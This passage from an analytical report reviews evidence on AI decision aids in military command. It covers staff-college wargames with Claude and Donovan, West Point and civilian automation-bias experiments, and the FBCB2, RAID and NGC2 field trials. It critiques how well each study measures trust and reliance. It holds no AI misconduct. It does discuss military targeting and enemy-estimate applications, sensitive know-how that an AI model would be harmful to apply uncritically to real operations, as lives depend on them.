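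Researchers can swap parts of COA-GPT without rebuilding the whole system, which lets them install a better language model as soon as one appears. But a good result with one model doesn't guarantee a good result with the next, so they would have to repeat the tests after every important change.

### Five things the enemy might do

*Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a student exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College that came closer to a running estimate. The students acted as a corps staff and had to judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. The group had no intelligence officer, so the students used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to help with the work.

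The model received the scenario documents, templates for staff products, and instructions to cite its sources and ask about anything unclear. It was then given 40 scripted reports, word for word. After each one, the model explained how the new report fitted the earlier ones and which enemy plan the report supported. About every ten reports, it also produced a table for the students to debate.

After all 40, the model gave a 60 to 65 per cent chance to an envelopment, an attack around the defenders' flank, at Lop Buri. It gave 30 to 35 per cent to an attack at Tak Fa, and less than 5 per cent to the rest. The students thought the heavy bridging equipment on the route to Tak Fa deserved more weight than the model gave it. An army rarely commits such equipment to an attack that is only meant to hold the defenders in place.

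A single weight like this can reverse an estimate. Suppose the other evidence favours Lop Buri by three to one. If heavy bridging is one and a half times as likely to appear when the target is Tak Fa as when it is Lop Buri, the odds in favour of Lop Buri fall to two to one. If it is four times as likely, the odds become four to three in favour of Tak Fa. Nobody can look up the right multiplier, because it depends on how this enemy uses its engineers and whether it would move bridges as a deception.

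Noll and McConnell don't report which plan the enemy was following or how a group without AI performed. Their account is evidence that the method is workable and that students can argue with a model instead of accepting its answer, but it doesn't measure speed, accuracy or the quality of the final decision.

Even a correct answer would have shown little about whether the 60 to 65 per cent figure was accurate. Over 20 exercises, a forecast with a 62 per cent chance of being right would be right about 12 times, and one with a 50 per cent chance about 10 times, a difference that chance could easily hide.

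### Staff-college wargames

A wargame at the Army War College on 18 July 2025 shows what can happen after a staff receives a bad plan. The players were taking a course for officers of theatre armies, the headquarters that run Army operations across a region. One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that used the GPT-4o language model on a classified network. The team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

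The AI system Donovan produced a plan that looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the problem thirty minutes into play, but one member still replied, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, believe the delay in changing the plan nearly made the team lose the game. They describe the effect as anchoring, in which a first suggestion limits what people consider afterwards. The member's reply is also a clear case of overreliance, because the team already had evidence that the plan was wrong.

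This is one of the few trials that tracked what people did with a plan. But Wilcox and Metcalf give no scores for teams with and without Donovan, and they call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". A confident colonel's first plan can also anchor a team. To separate that effect from the AI's, the organisers would have to give some teams the same flawed plan under a human planner's name.

Their second example is weaker. On 1 July 2025, new Army strategists practised a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. The students never considered Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't mention it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason about situations without precedent. One omission by one model can't support such a broad claim, particularly when the students made it too. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan. A safer conclusion is that software working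 from a staff's own documents may repeat the staff's omissions. The exercise had no opponent's score or comparison group.

The Command and General Staff College also used AI in a two-week exercise with 61 students, who played the staff of the 25th Infantry Division. The AI played the corps above them, according to an instructor's account in Small Wars Journal, *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026). The AI wrote updates on the enemy, assessed the damage from attacks and produced daily reports for neighbouring divisions. By the third day it was projecting the enemy's order of march, tempo and likely objectives five days ahead.

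Those projections can't count as evidence of accuracy, because the software helped create the enemy situation it was projecting, and the instructors fed its summaries back into it. If it wrote on Monday that the enemy was moving south, and predicted on Tuesday that the enemy would continue south, it was partly predicting a scenario it had helped write. That was acceptable for its purpose, which was to keep the exercise moving.

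Intelligence and executive summaries grew from at most three pages in earlier years to an average of 20. The article describes this as greater depth but also warns that AI can produce long, shallow documents. Villanueva and colleagues, who want staffs to give commanders conclusions instead of raw data, would probably question whether the extra pages help a commander. The exercise did not measure the quality of the students' decisions or compare their performance with that of students without AI.

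### Why a viable plan can lose

A judge who calls a plan viable usually means that the force has enough fuel, time and weapons to carry it out, but the plan can still fail if the data behind it are wrong. For example, a plan might assign two missiles to each of three air-defence sites, based on a briefing that gives each missile an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. The chance of destroying all three sites would then be 88 per cent. If each missile's real chance is 50 per cent, the plan's chance of success falls to 42 per cent, although the force still has the resources to carry it out. Gallitelli cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that forces consistently overestimate their weapons before using them in war.

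The enemy can also supply false data, as he did with the wrecked cars in the convoy example. War on the Rocks warns that better models may make weak assumptions harder to notice, because the arguments built on them will be more persuasive. An officer who built the plan himself would at least know which of its assumptions were guesses.

A plan based on accurate data can still fail against an enemy who expects it. Suppose a battalion can attack along a short road or a long one, and the enemy has enough troops to guard only one. On the short road, the attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the road is unguarded and 20 per cent if it is guarded. On the long road, the figures are 60 and 20 per cent. Both plans are feasible, and the short road is never the worse choice if the planner makes the same assumption for each road about whether it is guarded.

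If the software always recommends the short road, an enemy who has watched a few attacks will guard it, and attacks will then succeed only 20 per cent of the time. A commander who chooses at random, taking the short road in 40 per cent of attacks and the long road in the rest, succeeds 44 per cent of the time whichever road the enemy guards. Judges who rate one plan at a time could approve the short road every time. They would need to watch the software face the same opponent repeatedly to discover that its plans had become predictable.

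## Experiments and surveys on how far officers trust and follow AI

Researchers have measured how often people follow wrong AI advice and reject correct advice, but mostly with cadets and civilians, and on tasks much simpler than a running estimate.

### Soldiers in charge of robots

In an Army Research Laboratory study dated 30 September 2026, 13 serving soldiers spent two weeks operating a simulated formation of a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and small drones against a human-controlled enemy. Military Times reports that the soldiers adapted quickly, found effective ways to coordinate, and rated their workload about the same as missions became more complex.

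The workload result is encouraging, but the soldiers may have either learnt to supervise the robots efficiently or stopped checking them. The press account omits the figures that would help distinguish these explanations, which are how often the soldiers checked a robot's report and how many false reports they missed. The soldiers were also supervising machines that carried out tasks, and nobody tested whether they would notice a wrong estimate of the enemy. A second study from the laboratory, on robots that scout ahead of a unit, still lists soldiers' trust in the robots as a subject that needs more research.

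### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten real rounds, each with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw an answer said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could switch to it or keep their own. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so about half of it was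 wrong. For the main comparison, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check every feature against a guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice, without advice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, when the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
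| Average score for trust in AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, possibly because they were better at the task. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is about what guessing would achieve, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to his first answer. The difference remains clear in the statistical model behind the third row, which adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, since a person who guesses will get at least four of them right 19 per cent of the time.

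Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the same model, a participant's background in AI did not predict whether he or she followed wrong advice. If training protected the cadets, it may have been their training in making decisions under pressure. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, and 43 per cent were men, compared with 72 per cent of the cadets.

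The trust scores are almost the same, although the behaviour was very different. Stated trust did not predict who followed wrong advice either.

The experiment leaves out much of what makes a running estimate hard to judge. Cadets looked at an aircraft's fixed outline and had a guide showing what a hostile one looks like, whereas the invented battalion's intelligence officer had to judge where six missing vehicles might be. Participants couldn't revise an answer in rounds without advice, so the experiment couldn't measure the kind of automation bias in which an officer does nothing because the software gave no warning.

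### Turning down good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice.

The number of rounds casts doubt on these figures. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The cadets played about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, and random advice would have contradicted them in only about half of those. But the analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who was right, was told so by the AI and kept his answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

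The advice should have been right in about 258 of the 516 rounds. If cadets' first answers were right in 77 per cent of these, as in practice, they had about 59 mistakes to correct. They kept their first answer in 229 of these rounds. About 199 of those answers were already right, so they left about 30 mistakes uncorrected, or roughly half. This rough estimate changes a lot with the accuracy assumed, but it is enough to show that the near-identical percentages don't prove that cadets and civilians underrely equally.

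An officer who refused half of all useful corrections would still make many avoidable errors if the software were good. Suppose he judges 77 of 100 sightings correctly without help, the software judges 90 correctly, and their errors are independent. If he gives up a tenth of the right answers that the software wrongly contradicts, and accepts half of its useful corrections, he ends up with about 87 right answers. He loses less than one right answer by following bad advice and misses about ten by refusing good advice. If the software were right only half of the time, as the advice was in the experiment, he would lose about four and miss about six.

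The cadets might be less cautious with more accurate software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A fuel forecast that has been right for a month resembles the consistently accurate aid. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it can't show how months of use would change them. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with AI agents and found that researchers had paid little attention to how such teams develop over the long term.

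### Experience, rank and type of decision

The civilians in the West Point comparison came from a much larger experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They measured each person's background in AI by combining knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it.

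People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. When people were grouped only by familiarity, meaning how much they had heard or read about AI, the rate rose more sharply, from 19 to 29 per cent, then fell to 22 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

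The rates combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so a higher rate isn't necessarily overreliance. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The participants who had done badly in practice provide better evidence of good judgement. Among those in this group with little background in AI, only about half of the switches that changed the result were improvements, which is what switching at random would produce. Among those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent were improvements.

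People who got all five practice rounds wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right. Harder rounds raised the rate by about three percentage points. Officers working outside their speciality may therefore be more open to the software's advice, good or bad, than colleagues who know the subject.

These experiments can't show whether a colonel relies on AI differently from a lieutenant. All the West Point participants were cadets, and Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with sergeants, mid- and late-career officers, and officers of other services. Paul Lushenko's earlier work on the US military deals mainly with attitudes. In 2024 he and Robert Sparrow published a study of cadets' views on AI in future wars, and in 2025 he published a conjoint experiment, which asks people to judge descriptions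 whose features vary at random. According to Kahn and colleagues, this research shows that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding" of how forces should use and oversee it.

The West Point experiment adds to the surveys a record of what people did. An officer can sincerely say in a survey that he wants close human oversight and still accept a wrong answer when he has seven seconds to decide. But the experiment covers only one type of decision, and differences between its rates and those from other tasks could come from the people or the software as well as the type of decision.

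### When the mistake comes to light later

Cadets could tell at once whether the advice was right by looking at the guide again, but a commander who receives an enemy estimate and a fuel forecast in the morning may not learn until evening that something went wrong.

*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied a simplified version of this problem with 26 video-game players rather than officers. Each player commanded a naval force with five aircraft in six short games. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide. The screen showed a running score, but not which decision had caused a loss.

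Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending them together as soon as the enemy arrived, so its advice was worth overruling. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after bad games, players who kept the same approach to defence often changed the timing of their attacks, holding their aircraft back until later.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. The players' choices support only the weaker conclusion that they corrected the wrong decision. Both tasks used the same five aircraft, so holding back attackers could have been a sensible way to keep more for defence. The evidence is also limited, because twenty-six players with six games each give at most 130 pairs of consecutive games, and the finding about attacks comes from only some of those.

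The same confusion could easily arise in a command post. Suppose the invented battalion loses three vehicles to an ambush from the wood and then runs short of fuel. The enemy estimate missed the ambush, but the fuel forecast was correct for the planned route. A commander who sees only that the afternoon went badly may start adding a large margin to every fuel forecast and continue to believe the enemy symbols. The players had nobody to ask, whereas a real commander has officers who can reconstruct what happened, so the game doesn't show how much such a discussion would help. It also tested recommendations, not reports or predictions about the enemy.

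### A fast adviser and a slow one

A symbol is often already on a shared map before the officer looks at anything else. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) examined how the timing of advice affects people's answers. They tested 17 participants, whom they don't describe as military, in a virtual-reality drone flight. The participants had 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object that appeared on the ground was a target. The AI framed objects in red if it classified them as targets and in blue if it did not. One version of the AI answered at once, while the other was slower but more accurate.

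| | Fast, less accurate AI | Slow, more accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

When the fast AI was wrong, participants still gave the right answer in about half of the rounds. Anyone who always copied it would have got none of those rounds right, so Baker and colleagues overstate the response when they call it "blind compliance".

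Speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. But if participants had relied more on the AI that was usually right, they should have been misled by its rare errors more often, and they were misled less often. Timing is therefore a plausible explanation. Participants may have formed their own view before the slow AI answered, or some may have pressed the button without waiting for it.

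The researchers also combined the participants' answers by computer to simulate groups. When the AI was wrong, groups of eight reached 74 per cent accuracy with the fast version and 100 per cent with the slow one. The fast AI had led many people to make the same mistakes, so adding more people helped less. A shared data layer creates the same weakness when battalion and brigade both read one false label. The participants never spoke to each other, however, and discussion in a real staff might correct errors or introduce them.

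Officers usually have more than 2.5 seconds to work on a running estimate, so the experiment is most relevant to an officer who has to react to a new symbol at once. It doesn't show whether an intelligence officer with twenty minutes would still lean towards the first answer he saw.

### Remedies

Attempts to improve reliance can make it worse. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that a remedy improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six.

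Cadets switched answers more often when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they were told it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). The description made almost no difference to the matched civilians, who switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of rounds respectively. In the full nine-country sample, it mattered mainly to people who already had above-average trust in AI.

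Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested adviser is sensible, but the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, and the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. The label therefore made cadets more willing to switch even though the advice was no better. A label on real software could have the same effect if the developer had tested it under conditions different from those in which it is used.

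A confidence figure beside each estimate would be more specific. Half of the players in the naval game saw one, but Parakh and Feigh pooled both groups when they analysed changes in strategy, so those results don't show whether it helped. The figure also measured how strongly the software favoured its chosen action, not how often such actions succeed, so it could be high for a bad plan. A commander needs a figure that developers have checked against outcomes, so that estimates marked 80 per cent turn out right about 80 per cent of the time.

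The evidence that explaining an AI's output helps people judge when to trust it is mixed at best. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and check it independently. In the invented battalion, a paragraph explaining why the software expects armoured vehicles may be less useful than a button that opens the drone's video.

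Asking officers to form their own estimate first is a promising remedy, but none of these experiments tests it directly. Everyone in the aircraft experiments answered before receiving advice, which may partly explain the cadets' low rate of following wrong advice. That rate could be higher in a command post where the software's symbols are already on the map. Baker and colleagues' results also suggest that the remedy could help, because the slow AI gave people time to look first. A proper test would randomly assign officers to see the machine estimate before or after writing down their own, and count both kinds of error.

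Practice with known errors has somewhat more support. Parakh and Feigh describe an earlier experiment in which people judged whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules. Participants whose first AI suggestion was correct relied on the AI more, and showed more automation bias, than those whose first suggestion was incorrect. Together with Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate aids, this suggests that officers should see the software fail in training. The failures have to be realistic, because an officer who has seen the software fail ten times in a morning may reject it even if it is right 90% of the time.

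Baker and colleagues tried a more unusual remedy, using recordings of participants' brain activity to detect what they had seen before the AI influenced their answer. This raised the accuracy of simulated groups of eight from 74 to 82 per cent when the fast AI was wrong. The computer combined the answers differently afterwards, but the participants' behaviour did not change. The method also requires electrodes, which tired officers are unlikely to wear in a moving vehicle.

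The evidence on these remedies concerns behaviour more than stated trust. Participants in the aircraft experiments answered questions about trust only once, after the last round, so the results can't show whether the description of the adviser also changed their opinion of AI. Kahn and colleagues recommend measuring trust before and after people receive advice, which would reveal a remedy that makes officers more comfortable with the software but no better at spotting its mistakes.

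### Calls to build trust

Military discussions often treat trust as something to increase. One expert says the Air Force must build trust in AI (Barrett, 2026, *‘It’s not science fiction’*). Tucker writes that getting leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions (2026, *Will airmen trust AI?*). By contrast, Vice President JD Vance warned Air Force cadets in May 2026 not to "submit" to AI (Stassis, 2026, *Vance advises Air Force Academy graduates to not concede decision making*).

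Both messages are too general for the problem in the experiments. More trust helps an officer who refuses good corrections, but it could also make him accept more bad ones. A warning against submission could help him reject bad corrections but also make him refuse more good ones. The cadets handled wrong advice better than the civilians did, although average trust in AI was almost the same in both groups. This suggests that armies should train officers to tell good advice from bad.

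The services are starting with basic education. Military Times' *Air Force experimenting with using AI for promotion boards* (2026) reports that the Air Force's senior enlisted leader, David Wolfe, has assembled a team of about 100 people who are preparing training to give everyone basic AI literacy. About 500 sailors have taken a Navy orientation class, and the Navy's senior enlisted leader, John Perryman, said almost anybody can use large language models "with a little bit of training".

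He is probably right about using them, but Horowitz and Kahn's curve is a reason to test how such classes affect judgement. People with moderate familiarity with AI switched answers most often, and a short class might bring a complete novice to about that level. This is only a possibility, because the curve compares different people at one time and doesn't follow anyone through a course. The services could easily check by ending each class with a set of right and wrong AI answers and counting how many of each the students accept.

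Some reluctance to use AI comes more from unclear rules than from distrust. A survey of personnel at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona drew more than 170 responses. Many airmen recognised that AI was becoming important but were unsure how to use it effectively within the rules, according to EIN Presswire's *Luke Air Force Base shaping how the Air Force integrates artificial intelligence*. The survey team warned that, without clear guidance and training, airmen might avoid AI altogether or turn to unapproved tools. Their examples were mostly office tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising information. But an officer in a command post could also ignore a fuel forecast because nobody has told him whether he may base an order on it. A clear rule would help him more than efforts to raise his trust.

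## The first field trials with soldiers, 1997 to 2007

Most of the wargames and experiments described so far took place indoors, where the software received its data without trouble. In the field, reports travel by radio between moving vehicles, and an officer reading a screen may also be directing platoons. In 1997, the US Army tested networked command software under those conditions in an experiment called Task Force XXI. The experiment didn't test AI, but it tested the system of vehicle computers through which a company commander used RAID ten years later.

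### A brigade with computers in its vehicles

Task Force XXI used a prototype of Force XXI Battle Command, Brigade and Below (FBCB2), which put computers in vehicles and linked them by radio. According to GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1998), the design called for a map with symbols for friendly and enemy forces. Software would automatically combine positions from satellite navigation, intelligence, and data on each vehicle's fuel and ammunition. FBCB2 was meant to share reports, not to calculate where a hidden enemy might be.

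The Army expected a digitally connected brigade to be more lethal, survive better and operate at a higher tempo. This hypothesis, quoted in Strayer's *The Use of Advanced Warfighting Experiments to Support Acquisition Decisions* (1999), contains no figure for the size of these gains. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1995) had called for specific, measurable goals for each experiment.

In November 1996, some 500 soldiers set up the brigade's command posts in Texas and fought a simulated enemy (Gillert, 1996, *Force XXI*). The live exercise followed in March 1997 at the National Training Center. The 1st Brigade of the 4th Infantry Division, the division that now tests NGC2, spent two weeks there fighting the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy (unit names from Hanna, 1997, *Task Force XXI*). Laser equipment recorded the results of engagements, computers logged digital messages,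 and experts watched how the units used the new equipment.

### The live brigade and the modelled one

The Army's test command did not find the brigade significantly more effective than ordinary units that had fought the same opponent. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1999) compares that finding with two later analyses, which were more favourable.

| Evaluation | Forces | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Live exercise, March 1997 | A real brigade with prototype equipment | No significant increase in effectiveness |
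| Model built on data from that exercise | A simulated brigade that relied more heavily on its digital information | Increased effectiveness |
| Division exercise, November 1997 | Real command posts directing simulated units | More lethal, better at surviving and better able to control the tempo |

GAO judged the overall results inconclusive. After the live exercise, the analysts used modelling to estimate how well the brigade would have done if its soldiers had made more use of the information on their screens.

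Whether the soldiers relied too little on their screens depends on how good the information was. If the screens were accurate and soldiers ignored them out of habit, the model shows how much the brigade lost as a result, but soldiers may have been right to ignore screens that were often incomplete. The 1998 GAO report supports the second explanation, at least in part. The Army's test command and the Pentagon's test office both found problems including poor message completion, weak digital connections, immature equipment and inadequate training.

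If a sighting has to cross three radio links that each deliver 80 per cent of messages, only 51 per cent of sightings reach the last screen. A company commander therefore has good reason to doubt that a road is empty when his map shows nothing on it. GAO's summary of the model doesn't mention lost messages. If the analysts left them out, they gave the simulated brigade better information than the real one had.

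A team of retired officers who observed the exercise for the Pentagon's test office also concluded that the brigade was no more lethal than conventional forces. The brigade suffered more friendly fire than usual at the training center, according to Microwave Journal's *News from Washington*, which repeats a report in Defense Daily. This is surprising, because a map of friendly positions should help soldiers avoid shooting at each other. The article doesn't explain the friendly fire. A gunner might have assumed that a vehicle with no friendly symbol was hostile, which would be overreliance on an incomplete map, but poor training could also have been the cause.

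The Army's account was more positive. According to Strayer, General William Hartzog, who headed the Army's training and doctrine command, said that about 85 per cent of the prototypes had performed to requirements. This is compatible with the testers' finding, because equipment can meet its specification without helping a brigade to win.

### What one exercise could show

A single exercise could easily have missed a real improvement. Suppose, as an invented example, that ordinary brigades destroy an average of 40 per cent of the opposing force, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that computers raise the average to 50 per cent. If one digital brigade scored 50, about one ordinary brigade in six would do at least as well. Over twelve digital brigades, the uncertainty in the average would fall to about 3 points, and a gain of 10 would be clear. Strayer reports that researchers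 at RAND, a policy research organisation, thought at least twelve exercises were necessary for statistically meaningful results.

The Army had also planned to try more than 90 new technologies and other innovations at once, so nobody could isolate the effect of any one of them. Training took priority over collecting data. The training center makes its battles hard for visiting units to win, and keeping the two sides suitably matched may have hidden some of the equipment's effect. The live result is therefore only weak evidence that the computers were useless, and none that they worked.

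Such an exercise is better at finding faults, but this is useful only if somebody fixes them. For *The Use of Advanced Warfighting Experiments to Support Acquisition Decisions*, Strayer, Hoivik and Hocevar (2000) surveyed the managers and user representatives of 35 of the technologies and received 38 replies. The respondents said they had fully or mostly carried out 52 per cent of the testers' recommendations and had not acted at all on 30 per cent, most often because they lacked money.

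The Army kept buying FBCB2 while it waited for conclusive tests. In 1999 it planned to spend $128.5 million on 3,098 units over two years, before the first full operational test in November 2001. GAO recommended that the Army confirm the expected gains in one division before equipping others.

GAO also described a problem with the command-post software that FBCB2 was meant to work with. When an officer changed a friendly unit's position in one system, the artillery and air-defence systems didn't update automatically, so somebody had to retype the change or send a message to the other databases. Two screens in the same headquarters could therefore show different positions for the same company, and software that read only one database would repeat any errors in it. NGC2's common data layer addresses this problem.

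### RAID at Fort Dix

In August 2007 DARPA tested RAID in a live-force trial at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Kott and Milks place the trial at Fort Monmouth, but according to Kott's magazine article, reprinted in *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind*, Fort Monmouth was the headquarters of the Army organisation responsible for the experiment.

The company commander and his subordinates used RAID through FBCB2 in a command vehicle. The battalion staff had it on a workstation in their command post, and a platoon leader could see its estimates on his own FBCB2 display.

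Before and during each mission, RAID continuously read friendly positions and reports of enemy sightings from FBCB2. The battalion intelligence officer or the company commander could add information and assumptions through an experimental screen. RAID could also use any database records of earlier incidents in the area. It then estimated where the enemy was and what he would probably do, including likely ambushes, roadside bombs, hidden positions and routes for infiltration or retreat.

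Kott's article reports that people in the vehicle made dozens of requests during a typical mission of several hours, and that RAID answered them quickly. Thirty-six requests in four hours, for example, would be about one every seven minutes, similar to how often commanders had consulted RAID in the wargames. The trial showed that soldiers could operate RAID in a vehicle, and that it could work with a network the Army already used, whereas in the wargames a simulator had supplied the reports.

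### The vehicle and the command post

The published accounts identify who had access to RAID and who could enter assumptions, but they don't compare how the two echelons used it. The last three rows of this table are inferences from the officers' jobs and equipment.

| | Company commander in the vehicle | Battalion staff in the command post |
|---|---|---|
| Access (stated) | FBCB2 display | Workstation |
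| Assumptions (stated) | Commander could enter them | Intelligence officer could enter them |
| Time to read (inferred) | Short, between orders to platoons | Longer, with several people to share the work |
| Ways to question an estimate (inferred) | Look at the ground or ask a platoon | Compare reports and ask for more reconnaissance |
| Missing reports (inferred) | Likely to notice gaps in his own company's sightings | Better view of other companies, but less likely to notice one missing sighting |

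Waiting for an estimate would be a bigger problem for the company commander than for the battalion staff. In the wargames, RAID took between 30 seconds and five minutes to update its estimate, according to Kott and Milks. A vehicle moving at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in 30 seconds and 1.7 kilometres in five minutes. After the longer wait, a warning of an ambush might concern a street that the company has already passed. The battalion staff could still use the estimate because they are planning the next few hours.

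Operating the software is also a heavier burden in a vehicle. DARPA's target for the programme's last phase was for RAID to take only half of one person's time, which a battalion command post can probably spare more easily than a vehicle crew. Neither account reports whether RAID met that target with the soldiers at Fort Dix.

An assumption is harder to question if somebody else entered it. Suppose the battalion intelligence officer enters the assumption that the enemy will defend a bridge, and RAID then predicts an ambush in the wood beside it. The company commander sees the predicted ambush on his screen and sends a platoon to search the wood. If he had also seen the assumption, he could have objected that the enemy had been leaving the bridge all morning. The accounts don't explain whether one user could see another's assumptions, or which assumption RAID used when two officers disagreed.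 They also don't mention any way for the platoon leader to enter an assumption, although he was probably closest to the predicted ambush.

Missing reports are a risk at both echelons. If a platoon describes an enemy position over the voice radio and nobody enters it in FBCB2, the company commander knows about it but RAID has no record of it. He can discount an estimate that leaves the position out, while the battalion staff may accept the same estimate because nothing on their screen contradicts it. Slow links cause a similar problem. Chupko's *Army displays 100 technologies at end of 4-month test* reports that transmission time was an unexpected drawback for soldiers at one of the Army's later technology trials at Fort Dix.

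The battalion has more ways to check an estimate before a platoon's safety depends on it. Wayne Hall, a retired brigadier general quoted in Kott's article, suggested using RAID's predictions to decide where to point reconnaissance. The staff would then be testing the prediction, and if it were wrong, they would have wasted a drone flight. But Hall was commenting on RAID in general, not reporting what the staff did at Fort Dix.

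### Encouraging feedback, but no scores

Kott's article reports that soldiers gave the researchers "encouraging feedback" and suggested additional features. Neither the article nor Kott and Milks' paper gives the number of soldiers or missions, the accuracy of the estimates, how often an estimate changed an order, or any measurements of trust or reliance. The article concludes from both the wargames and the live trial that RAID was at least comparable to a competent staff, but it describes a comparison with a staff only in the wargames.

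Without figures, the trial can't show whether soldiers relied on RAID too much, too little or about right. The lack of figures also isn't evidence that RAID performed badly or that soldiers distrusted it. The soldiers gave their opinions to the people who had built the software, so they may have been polite.

The dozens of requests show that people used RAID, but not what they did with its answers. Suppose the commander asked for 40 estimates and ignored 30. He judged the software well if 28 of those 30 were wrong, but relied on it far too little if 28 were right and would have improved his decisions. The log of requests would look the same in both cases. It also wouldn't show whether he asked often because he found the estimates useful, because the organisers wanted him to try the tool, or because he doubted the previous answer.

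To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to record what the commander planned before he saw each RAID estimate, the estimate itself, what he then did and where the enemy really was. Researchers could, in principle, measure soldiers' decisions. *Cognitive Impact of a C4ISR Tactical Network* describes a study in which soldiers acted as two reconnaissance platoons and researchers examined how networked information affected the accuracy and timeliness of decisions.

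### Into Army systems

DARPA intended RAID to become part of the Distributed Common Ground System-Army (DCGS-A), the Army's system for combining intelligence. In early 2007, before the Fort Dix trial, the two programmes connected RAID to parts of DCGS-A and tested them together on realistic data and scenarios. According to Kott's article, the test confirmed that integration was technically feasible.

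Alan Hansen, who directed the DCGS-A integration laboratory, wanted to divide RAID into separate services. An officer could then request an estimate of roadside bombs without running the rest of the software. This would make RAID easier to adopt, but it could also separate an estimate from its assumptions. RAID predicted enemy moves partly by assuming what friendly forces would do, so an officer who received only the prediction might not know that it assumed his company would take a route it had since abandoned.

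The Army also pursued a closer link between RAID and FBCB2. In November 2007 Stilman Advanced Strategies, one of RAID's developers, announced a two-year contract for this work (*Stilman to apply DARPA RAID technology to Army FBCB2 battle-management program*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2007). The new version was to show several possible enemy moves, such as the most likely and the most dangerous, and let officers test different assumptions. This would have given a company commander a way to challenge the battalion's view of the enemy, if he had time to use it.

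It is unclear how much of this reached ordinary units. Kott and Milks write that the Army had been adopting RAID for its intelligence and command systems, but they cite only an interview with Kott and an article by him. For DCGS-A, they describe only the plans as of 2007 to put RAID into an experimental version and assess its value to users. A later tool called LG-RAID, named after the linguistic geometry in the original, ran on soldiers' own devices and in vehicles during four training exercises at Fort Dix. Those soldiers belonged to the Army's experimental force, so this was still a trial rather than routine use.

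## Army field exercises of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, 28 years after Task Force XXI, the Army returned to Fort Irwin with an early version of NGC2, its new networked command software. One armoured battalion carried it in its vehicles. By July 2026, a division headquarters and several brigades were using NGC2 in the same desert, and Army leaders declared it "ready to scale".

The exercises showed that soldiers can run the system in the field, but produced much less public evidence on whether its estimates were right or whether officers followed them when they should have.

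### From one battalion to a division

Project Convergence Capstone 5, a trial held in March 2025, linked the battalion to brigade, division and corps command posts. Heininger (2025), in *Soldiers experiment with Next-Generation C2 at Project Convergence*, calls it a "proof of principle". Soldiers told her that messages arrived faster and that the system was easy to learn. A platoon sergeant liked being able to send colleagues an image and ask whether they could see the same thing. That can help a running estimate, because somebody near the front can correct a report quickly. But the soldiers were praising communications, and none described a prediction made by software.

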